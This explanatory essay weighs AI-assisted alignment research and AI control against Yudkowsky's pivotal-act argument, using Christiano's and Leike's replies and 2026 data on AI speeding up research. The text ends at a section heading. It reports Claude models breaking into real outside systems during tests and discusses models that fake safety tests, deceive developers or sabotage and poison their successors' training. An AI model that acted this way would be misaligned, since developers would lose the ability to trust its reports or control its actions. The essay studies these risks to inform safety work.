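# AI-assisted alignment research and AI control as alternatives to a decisive pivotal act

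## What was the pivotal act argument, and what is proposed instead?

A pivotal act is a single large action, done with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) that humanity will not survive without one. The work is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or outdoes people at nearly all mental work, will kill everyone.

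Some researchers who share much of Yudkowsky's worry propose using AI systems that are not yet overwhelmingly superhuman to do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. They would also put safeguards around any system they cannot trust. This approach does not depend on a single decisive act.

### Background

An automated training process produces an AI model's behaviour by adjusting billions or even trillions of numbers inside the model, so engineers do not write that behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with any certainty how the resulting model would act in situations that differ from its training. Alignment means making the model pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody can check it, and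 a model that pursues something else is misaligned.

Misalignment can be mundane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making its answers more accurate. This raises a concern for any plan in which people judge research written by an AI.

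According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), the leading developers have not yet found a clear method for training models to reliably pursue the intended goals, and it is increasingly hard to tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one by testing.

Scheming means strategically pursuing a hidden aim. A scheming system would behave well in tests because good behaviour keeps it in use, so developers would learn little from a clean test record. The evidence that AI systems scheme is suggestive but has large gaps. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated strategic deception "weakly plausible". Several independent experiments had produced deceptive behaviour, but they used artificial prompts, so it is unclear whether the models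 were pursuing a goal or matching a pattern. The rating measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability of scheming. Developers have released much stronger systems since mid-2025.

The acute risk period is the time when some developer could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity. A system is passively safe if it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals; Yudkowsky's example is a sponge. He compares a system that could carry out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the design features that prevent a meltdown.

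According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the capabilities to cause it or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. The dispute over pivotal acts is mostly among people who take the danger seriously but disagree about what to do.

### The argument for a pivotal act

MIRI outlined the argument years before Yudkowsky's list. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and reasoned backwards. To choose such a future well, people would need a long stable period. Before that, somebody would have to end the acute risk period, which would take some new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was an AGI working on a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The AGI should have only the capabilities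 it needed for those tasks, since MIRI expected every extra capability to make alignment harder. The project that built it would also need a large enough lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety.

Yudkowsky kept this structure in 2022, but with much less hope. He set a low bar for success and would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

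Point 3 of the 2022 list is that nobody will get those retries. Developers can learn a lot from weak systems, whose failures kill nobody, but at some level of capability a misaligned system kills everyone and the mistake can't be corrected. Yudkowsky calls the first operation at this level the "first critical try". His examples include a system that can design molecular machinery and pay someone online to combine the ingredients, and a system that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

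Yudkowsky thinks a careful developer can't solve the problem by never making the critical try, because if it stops at a passively safe system, someone else can still build the dangerous one. He supposed that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

Point 6 follows from this. While only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it to stop all the rest. A weak aligned system can't do that, so the developer has to align one that can do, in Yudkowsky's words, "some single very large thing".

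Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the world's graphics processing units, the chips on which companies train and run AI models. He wrote that he does not advocate this, though readers have often taken it for a plan. Tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world, and he thought that aligning an AI to direct them in such an enormously complicated environment would be needlessly difficult. He chose the example because he believed that every known pivotal act was outside the range of what people will discuss politely, and if this one made a listener indignant, he could reply that he did not propose to do it. He considers it a "mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would take. He also uses it to test clever alignment proposals, by asking how one could use them to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that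 either the system could not do anything so powerful or it would not be easy to align.

The example weakens the argument because point 6 gives no preferred act in its place, so readers can't check how mild the overestimate is. If a much smaller action would be enough, the required AI might be much less dangerous.

In point 7, Yudkowsky says there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. He argues that other developers do not want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as whoever tries to stop them. If people could stop them without AI, they could do so today, and they cannot. The AI must therefore do something that people were not close to working out for themselves, and an AI that capable is not passively safe. He is scornful of gentler ideas, such as improving public debate by having a language model post scientifically literate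 arguments on Twitter. He grants that this might be pleasant, but says it would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, answered the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He began with their substantial agreements. He also thinks that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He thinks catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, without a strong consensus that they are dangerous, and that persuading the world not to build them is a kind of political problem that countries have often failed to solve.

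Christiano's fifth disagreement is that the notion of a pivotal act is misguided, because aligned AI systems can reduce the period of risk by less dramatic means. They can advance alignment research, helping developers learn sooner how to build the next system safely. They can demonstrate the danger convincingly, which might give governments and competitors a reason to hold back. They can also consume the "free energy" that a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. Christiano does not define the phrase, but it plausibly covers things like insecure software, idle computing power and profitable work that nobody is doing yet. If well-behaved systems have already fixed the software and taken the work, a rogue system has less to exploit. The total effect of these efforts can be large even if none of them is pivotal. He also says that the search for single decisive acts gives people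 an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should be doing.

An example with invented numbers helps show when partial measures add up. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% in each year of a ten-year risk period, humanity survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Halving both the yearly risk and the length of the period raises this to 0.95⁵, or about 77%, without any pivotal act. If the yearly risk starts at 90%, which is nearer to Yudkowsky's picture of a world where several developers have dangerous systems, the same two halvings leave the probability of survival at 0.55⁵, or about 5%. At that level of danger, only something close to a complete stop helps much.

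Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the danger builds up gradually or is close to fatal from the moment it appears. Christiano expects it to build up gradually. He argues that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Yudkowsky does acknowledge in point 3 that weaker systems yield information, so they disagree about how far lessons from those systems apply to dangerous ones.

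Christiano's reply also exposes a gap in point 7. People may be unable to do a task because it needs ideas they could not have, or only because it takes more work than they can do in time. Christiano stresses that AI systems are fast and cheap, and expects this to make them transformative well before they understand most of the world better than people do. Thousands of copies of a merely competent researcher could finish work that no existing team would finish in time. Yudkowsky could answer that a very large number of competent copies working together may not be passively safe, even if each copy is, and that finishing the research does not by itself stop a rival.

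Christiano also objected on political grounds. Many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts would have an AI laboratory gain overwhelming power and use it for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate terms to the whole world, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought that success through ordinary policy influence would be historically unusual, but still much more likely than survival is by Yudkowsky's overall estimate.

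Christiano noted that he was stating his disagreements mostly without argument, and the fifth is a fair example. It lists three ways to lower the risk but gives no estimate of how much any of them would lower it and no account of when the risk period would end. It is a reasonable objection to the claim that only a single act could work, but it lacks detail as a plan, which later work has had to supply.

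### Two proposals: AI-assisted alignment and AI control

That later work contains two proposals which people often run together. They differ in what they need to be true of the AI.

AI-assisted alignment uses AI systems to do alignment research, so it needs systems that can be trusted with that work. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outline one version in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Copies of each AI agent work with people on techniques for aligning the next, more capable agent, and people delegate more of the research as the agents improve. The hope is that if each increase in capability is small, the current agent will be able to do the extra research it requires. The plan requires that the initial agent is not scheming.

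AI control is for cases where developers cannot be sure that an AI is aligned. Its safeguards are meant to keep the use of the AI acceptably safe even if the AI is misaligned and working against them. UK AISI lists computer security, AI monitors and human auditing among the promising measures. Researchers test such measures with a red team, which plays the attacker and uses stand-in models to simulate what a misaligned system would do.

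Suppose a company asks a model to write a test that will detect deception in the company's next model. Under AI-assisted alignment, the company relies on the model to make an honest attempt, while under AI control it allows for the possibility that the model will deliberately leave a flaw in the test. It might use a weaker but more trusted model to review the code, pay people to audit a sample of the work, and deny the model that wrote the test any access to the next model's training data. The last precaution addresses a risk described in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, that a misaligned agent with an employee's permissions could poison training data or undermine safety research, and so make its successor misaligned too.

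A developer can use both approaches at once, and probably should, since it will seldom know which kind of system it has. Uuk and colleagues write that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, because enough safeguards might still contain an unaligned system. But control does not change the system's aims. At best it yields useful labour from systems weak enough for the safeguards to hold, and somebody still has to use that labour to find a way of aligning stronger ones.

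Researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, doubt both proposals. Scher and colleagues argue that automating alignment research requires early AGIs that are either aligned or misaligned but still productive under control. They consider each unlikely on its face, and think it would be hard to justify confidence that at least one will hold. They concede that the approach might work if companies had a detailed plan and acted with much more caution than the AI field shows today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. They acknowledge that their arguments on this point are brief. Instead of a pivotal act by a laboratory, they now want governments, led by the United States and China, to agree to halt progress towards superintelligence until the critical alignment problems are solved, which could take decades.

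For AI-assisted alignment and control to take the place of a pivotal act, four things have to hold:

- AI systems have to do useful alignment research before they become seriously dangerous. If usefulness and danger arrive together, then switching on the research assistant is itself the critical try.
- People have to be able to check the results, which Christiano thinks much easier than producing them and Yudkowsky thinks they could not do where it matters.
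- Safeguards have to withstand sabotage for as long as developers cannot rule out that the system doing the research is scheming.
- There has to be an answer to other developers. One company's aligned AI does not make another company's AI safe, so either the methods must spread to everyone able to build a dangerous system, or something must hold the rest back.

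## Can AI speed up alignment research before it becomes dangerous?

Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems could do much useful alignment research before they were strong enough to overpower people. Christiano expects them to be a great help well before then. AI systems now do a large share of the research work at some companies, so these predictions can now be partly checked.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for doubt

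Developers can easily train a system on tasks where failure does little harm, because they can let it fail a million times. In point 11 of the 2022 list, which MIRI publishes on its website, Yudkowsky argues that no pivotal act is like that. Nobody can afford a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, or make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs without other people noticing. The system would have to learn on safe tasks that are easy to repeat, then do something huge and quite different in the real world. Both its skills and its alignment would have to generalise far beyond its training.

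Point 12 is that a more intelligent system is in a new situation even if the world around it stays the same, because it has options that a weaker system lacked. New problems can appear, and problems that developers had patched can return. For example, a model that cannot tell a test from real use will behave the same way in both, so its developer may conclude that its good behaviour is dependable. A later model that can tell the difference might behave well only in tests, and developers could not have predicted this from the earlier results.

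Point 13 concerns the order in which alignment problems appear. Yudkowsky considers a system that deliberately changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this problem falls about midway in the order, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after systems have started to deceive their developers. He allows that researchers could deliberately produce later problems in weaker systems and study them there. But he is openly sceptical that they could foresee all the dangerous problems, produce them, and find laboratory solutions that still work on an actual superintelligence, all of which would be necessary.

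Some of these points matter more than others for an AI research assistant. Point 11 is about pivotal acts, whereas much alignment research consists of writing code, running experiments on small models and interpreting the results. An AI can practise these tasks with few resources, and its failures would not be dangerous. Points 12 and 13 are more serious because they concern what the research produces. Even an AI that was an excellent and honest researcher could develop methods that work on every system available to it but fail on the first dangerous one.

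### Christiano's case for early help

Christiano expects AI systems to do research and development in much the way people do and to get gradually better at it, so he doesn't consider "smart enough to improve itself" an important threshold (*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, disagreement 4). He thinks Yudkowsky imagines very fast self-improvement starting before AI can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment, and finds this mostly unjustified.

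In his seventh disagreement, Christiano applies this to alignment. He argues that AI systems will make small contributions by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and suggesting changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they can probably also greatly accelerate alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, since there is no guarantee that AI will solve alignment if people can't. He claims only that AI self-improvement need not put developers straight into a lethal situation, because the same systems will also help alignment research succeed sooner.

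Christiano says in his fifteenth disagreement that Yudkowsky's point 11 has the wrong sort of system in mind. He says developers will train early transformative systems on smaller tasks with short feedback loops, then combine these abilities in large projects that involve many people at first and fewer as automation increases. No system would have to go straight from toy problems to nanotechnology unaided. He replies similarly to point 12 that developers train continuously as intelligence rises, so no existing method depends on one drastic jump from low intelligence to high.

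In his sixteenth disagreement, he replies to point 13 that researchers can study the deception problem in advance. If they fail to solve it, they will not notice the problems behind it, but they will already have lost. If they solve it, they can then study the rest. The order in which the problems appear therefore has little effect on the overall chance of success.

This reply assumes that researchers will know whether they have solved deception. A method that stops only the deception people can detect would look like a solution. The reply also doesn't account for how little time researchers would have to work on problems that appear late, even if those problems aren't hidden.

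### A race between two speeds

A simple model with invented numbers shows what Christiano's argument needs. Suppose alignment would take *A* months of research at the pace that held before AI began to help, and that at the old pace dangerous systems are *D* months away. AI then multiplies the speed of alignment research by *a* and the speed of capability research by *c*. Alignment now takes *A*/*a* months and the danger arrives after *D*/*c* months. Alignment comes first only if

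*A*/*a* < *D*/*c*, or equivalently *a*/*c* > *A*/*D*.

With *A* = 36 and *D* = 24, the ratio *a*/*c* must exceed 1.5 for alignment to be ready first. If AI doubles both speeds, alignment takes 18 months and the danger arrives after 12. If AI multiplies both by ten, alignment takes 3.6 months and the danger arrives after 2.4. Speeding up both equally brings both dates closer but doesn't change which comes first. Christiano's seventh disagreement therefore helps only if AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, or if alignment was going to be ready in time anyway.

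Point 13 makes the condition stricter. Suppose 12 of the 36 months of alignment work concern problems that first appear 20 months into the 24-month path to danger. That leaves four months at the old pace for 12 months of work, so *a*/*c* must exceed 12/4 = 3. If the problems first appear at month 24 or later, no ratio is high enough. Producing them early in weaker systems, as Christiano proposes, relaxes the condition again.

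Developers can raise the ratio by giving more of their AI agents' time to alignment or by holding *c* down, which is one reason for the recent calls to slow development. Nobody knows *A* or *D*, and "solving alignment" may not be a job with a definite end, but the model is still useful because it identifies the quantity to look for. Reports that AI is speeding up research at an AI company are not reassuring unless they also specify which research.

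### How much faster capability research has become

The best estimate of *c* comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied internal data from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. In passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

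The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration today, although other causes likely played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to more than 1.5 times its earlier level.

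AI mostly assists people and does not yet do much entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further in the next twelve months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating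 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. The doubling is a judgement by people with unusually good access, and it covers only Anthropic.

Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than double the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Ajeya Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before for the product to grow twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour,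 so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. New improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times the labour, though she stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model report a similar figure, putting their own productivity at about twelve times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Code volume is an even less reliable measure. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude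 ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Progress rose only about twofold, while code output rose more than 45-fold and labour perhaps tenfold. If AI is reported to have made alignment researchers ten times as productive, their research has probably also sped up by much less than that.

Anthropic sets its own threshold for this sort of acceleration in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's contribution rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

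On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold "imminently". Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

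UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the first of these filings also warned that AI could speed up model development faster than Anthropic can develop, test and put in place safety measures for the models. The company added that it had not always recognised a large acceleration promptly. If a developer measures *c* only after a delay, it may learn too late that *a* was not high enough.

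### Experiments against human experts

METR's assessment shows how fast the whole process runs but not which research skills AI has. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results, which it calls experimental research taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested only described experiments, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran them. The 24 human experts they recruited worked the same way. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. For each problem, they then compared how much computing time the AI and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

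Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

The same study also measured the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing time they used. That quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models are getting much faster at matching experts, but their best results are improving at the same rate as before. Matching experts faster is very valuable in capability research, where developers are often tuning something that already works, but it may be less valuable in alignment research if the field still lacks a central idea.

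Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. The study therefore supports Christiano's claim that AI can contribute to research in this ordinary, piecemeal way, but mostly for work that counts towards *c*.

### Is alignment research speeding up as much?

With the invented figures for *A* and *D*, *a* must exceed 3 if *c* is 2. As *c* goes from 1.3 to 3, METR's wider range, that threshold rises from about 2 to 4.5. There seems to be no comparable public measurement of *a*, apart from some experiments with automated alignment researchers.

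Cotra's reasoning roughly applies to this question too. If alignment research depends equally on labour and computing power, researchers need nine times the labour to go three times as fast. If labour counts for 80% and computing power for 20%, they need about four times the labour. Much alignment research uses small models, so AI agents can make many attempts for the price of one large training run. This is a reason to think that *a* could be larger than *c*, provided AI helps alignment researchers as much as it helps their colleagues.

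AI may not be able to speed up alignment research before it becomes dangerous, because companies train models most effectively on tasks where a program can check the answer, which favours software engineering and much of capability research. Optimists reply that some alignment work also has checkable answers, such as spotting misbehaviour in records of what a model did, and that developers could deliberately train models for it. Sceptics answer that such training improves one skill only slightly beyond the rest, and that the most important alignment problems have answers that are hard to check.

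*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different benchmark from *TasteVal*, provides some evidence for the sceptics. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair. Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

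The test is small and dates from August 2026, and newer models may do better. It measures agreement with experts, not whether the chosen research would have worked, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them. Even so, the model was clearly worse than people at choosing what to work on, which is a large part of research.

A weak spot like this can limit the whole effort. Suppose that 12 of the 36 months of alignment work consist of judgement that AI cannot speed up. With *c* = 2, AI becomes dangerous after 12 months. The judgement alone takes that long, so alignment would not come first even if AI did the other 24 months of work in an afternoon.

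So far, the evidence for a large *c* is considerably better than the evidence for a large *a*. This is consistent with Christiano's claim, which was only that AI would be able to greatly accelerate alignment research by the time it doubled the pace of AI research. One company has more or less reached that point, so it should be possible to test whether he was right.

### What 2026 shows about danger

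Useful systems have so far come before catastrophic ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, although METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As Christiano expected, there therefore seems to be a stage at which AI helps a good deal with research but cannot overpower humanity. That stage may be short. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration, and Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

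AI systems can already do harm. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Its prospectus cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomy can lead to unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

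Both sides can use these incidents as evidence. People could investigate these real failures afterwards, which is the kind of learning before the critical try that Christiano predicted. But a system that can break into a few computers by mistake is partway to being able to break into enough of them to build its own successor, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of lethal ability. These failures were also easy to trace because the models were reckless and hid nothing, while point 13 is about models that leave no trail.

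### Which predictions have been tested

Christiano has predicted how AI would develop and enter research better than Yudkowsky has. As he said in his fifteenth disagreement, companies train models on very large numbers of short tasks with quick feedback, and people combine the resulting skills in larger projects. AI has also sped up AI research by assisting human researchers, with no sudden takeoff so far, which fits his fourth disagreement. Critics of Yudkowsky's 2022 list consider this strong evidence against it. They also complain that its central terms, such as a "dangerous" level of intelligence, are so loose that no existing model could contradict its claims.

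Defenders of the list reply that it was always about more capable systems than these. People still direct the research, and models still have trouble judging their own work over long periods. Points 12 and 13 describe a shift that comes when a system can do without its supervisors, and on this view no system can do that yet. Competition may also push people out of the process as AI becomes much faster than they are, which would remove the human involvement that Christiano relied on.

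Their best argument is that danger need not grow gradually just because capability does. It may stay near zero while capability climbs steadily, and start to rise only when capability passes a certain level. Three models in a row might pass their safety tests honestly, with nothing unusual in their records. The fourth, no bigger a step than the others, might be the first that can fake the tests until its developer puts it to work internally, where it could tamper with the training of every later model.

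If that is right, the steady progress since 2022 is good evidence about how AI research speeds up but rather weak evidence about when AI becomes dangerous. Developers who follow Christiano's approach would have to notice the change in the fourth model before they rely on it for alignment research, and they would mainly be using tests that the model has just learned to fake. Critics of the list answer that developers can use the third model to help design harder tests. Whether those tests are hard enough depends on how large the step between models is, and at Anthropic the steps have been arriving about twice as fast as they used to.

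## Can people check alignment research done by an AI?

Developers can't safely rely on alignment research produced by AI systems until somebody has worked out which of it is right, however quickly the systems produce it. Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't do this for any output powerful enough to matter. Christiano disagrees, and so does Jan Leike, who argued in 2022 and 2023, while leading alignment research at OpenAI, that research is easier to check than to produce.

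### The objection in the 2022 list

Yudkowsky makes the objection in points 28 to 31 of the list on MIRI's website, and above all in point 30. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. People can't carry out a pivotal act today, so an AI's plan for one will rely on things that the AI has worked out about the world and people have not.
2. People who lack that knowledge can't predict all the results of the plan. The AI considers options that would not occur to them (point 28), and its output has its real effects only after passing through a huge world that they partly understand (point 29).
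3. People can't judge the plan by how the AI behaves either. An AI that understands its situation can choose its behaviour to deceive them, even about how intelligent it is (point 31).
4. People need to know the results in advance, because nobody can reverse a mistake that kills everyone.
5. Therefore no AI output is powerful enough to save the world and also something that people can make safe by checking it first.

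Yudkowsky regards a plan that people could check in this way as another pivotal weak act, which he thinks doesn't exist. He says that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's plans, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. He argues that they couldn't be sure of understanding all the effects of a plan even if it came from a hostile human as clever as themselves. In point 36, which is about AI manipulating people, he gives the example of someone from the thirteenth century who could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that they have never heard of.

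It's doubtful that people can't check a plan just because they lack the knowledge behind it. People can often easily check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can try a suggested one in seconds, and the thirteenth-century reader could build the air conditioner and feel the cold air. But these checks only confirm the intended result. The safe might have an alarm, and the coolant might be poisonous. Showing that a plan has no disastrous side effects is usually much harder than showing that it does what its author promised, and Yudkowsky's premise is about all of the effects.

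In points 38 and 40 he also criticises the people who would review the research. He thinks the field of AI safety is making no real progress and could not recognise progress if it happened, because most researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He expects that a billion dollars of new funding would produce mostly noise. He also thinks brilliant people from other fields wouldn't help much, since they made their names in fields where results soon show who is right, and neither they nor their funders can tell good alignment work from bad. A large AI workforce would create much the same problem as the new funding, because it would produce far more research for the same people to judge.

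Yudkowsky sees slightly more hope in promising to pay large sums for good work once someone has produced it. That would work only if someone could eventually recognise good work, so he seems to think sound judgement is very scarce rather than impossible.

Christiano agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, because people drift towards whatever is easiest to work on. But he doesn't think Yudkowsky has any special expertise in how research advances, and mentions that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson. Human researchers also do much better than guessing on the benchmark by Baig and colleagues, so the field's judgements aren't pure noise, although the experts whose preferences the benchmark uses could all be wrong.

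### From a pivotal plan to a research paper

Point 30 is about sequences of actions, such as a plan for shutting down every GPU in the world. A research paper has no such effects on the world until somebody uses it. Its readers can take their time, ask the AI for explanations, try the method on a small model and discard whatever they don't understand. Leike says in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people have to mistrust the model anyway and throw out any work they can't rigorously evaluate.

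Applying point 30 to a paper assumes that a method good enough to align a dangerous system would rest on ideas that people couldn't follow even with help. Yudkowsky's own preamble counts against this assumption. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the situation to a change in how neural networks were built. For decades, most networks used a complicated mathematical function that worked badly when a network had many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with max(*x*, 0), an easily understood function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

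If alignment has solutions like that, people could understand one that an AI found. But they would still need a way to tell the real textbook from convincing fakes.

Yudkowsky's objection also holds only if testing the method on weaker systems would not expose its flaws. He argues for this in points 12 and 13, where he says that some problems appear only in more capable systems. Researchers could test max(*x*, 0) by training a network and seeing the improvement, but a method for aligning superintelligence gets its decisive test only when someone applies it to a superintelligence. His objection is therefore weak against most individual papers, but much stronger when a developer has to decide whether to rely on a method for a system that could kill everyone.

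### The case that checking is easier

Christiano replies to the objection in the nineteenth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He takes the objection to cover contributions to alignment research and calls it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He appeals to practical experience of research and development, where he says that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", but he gives no examples.

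Leike gives many examples of work that is easier to check than to do. Most computer scientists believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but can't always find quickly. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge an employee's work in much less time than it takes to do it.

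He also gives counterexamples. It's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without expensive laboratory equipment, so poor products flood the market. The supplements are perhaps the most worrying comparison for alignment. The market fails when buyers can't see the difference that matters and sellers make money from the differences buyers can see, even if nobody designs a pill to defeat inspection.

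For research, Leike's evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, though Leike finds it impressive. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), mostly on rejections. At that acceptance rate, committees that agreed 77% of the time would each still reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Leike claims only that reviewers can judge whether a paper is good enough for NeurIPS, which may not be the same as whether it advances knowledge.

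His better argument is that if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. Purely human research would then face the same problem. This is a good reply to people who distrust research done by AI but have faith in research done by humans, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who has little faith in either.

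Christiano's appeal to experience is also less secure than it sounds, because in ordinary research and development people can check much of the work by testing the results, as engineers do when they load a bridge and doctors do when they run a clinical trial. Christiano acknowledges in the same essay that alignment is unusual in this way. People normally settle hard disagreements about method by seeing what works, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. He expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, but he still thinks they can learn a lot from experiments, such as those on small models built to show alignment failures. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree partly about how much of the work belongs to those highest-level questions.

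### A proof, an experiment and an argument

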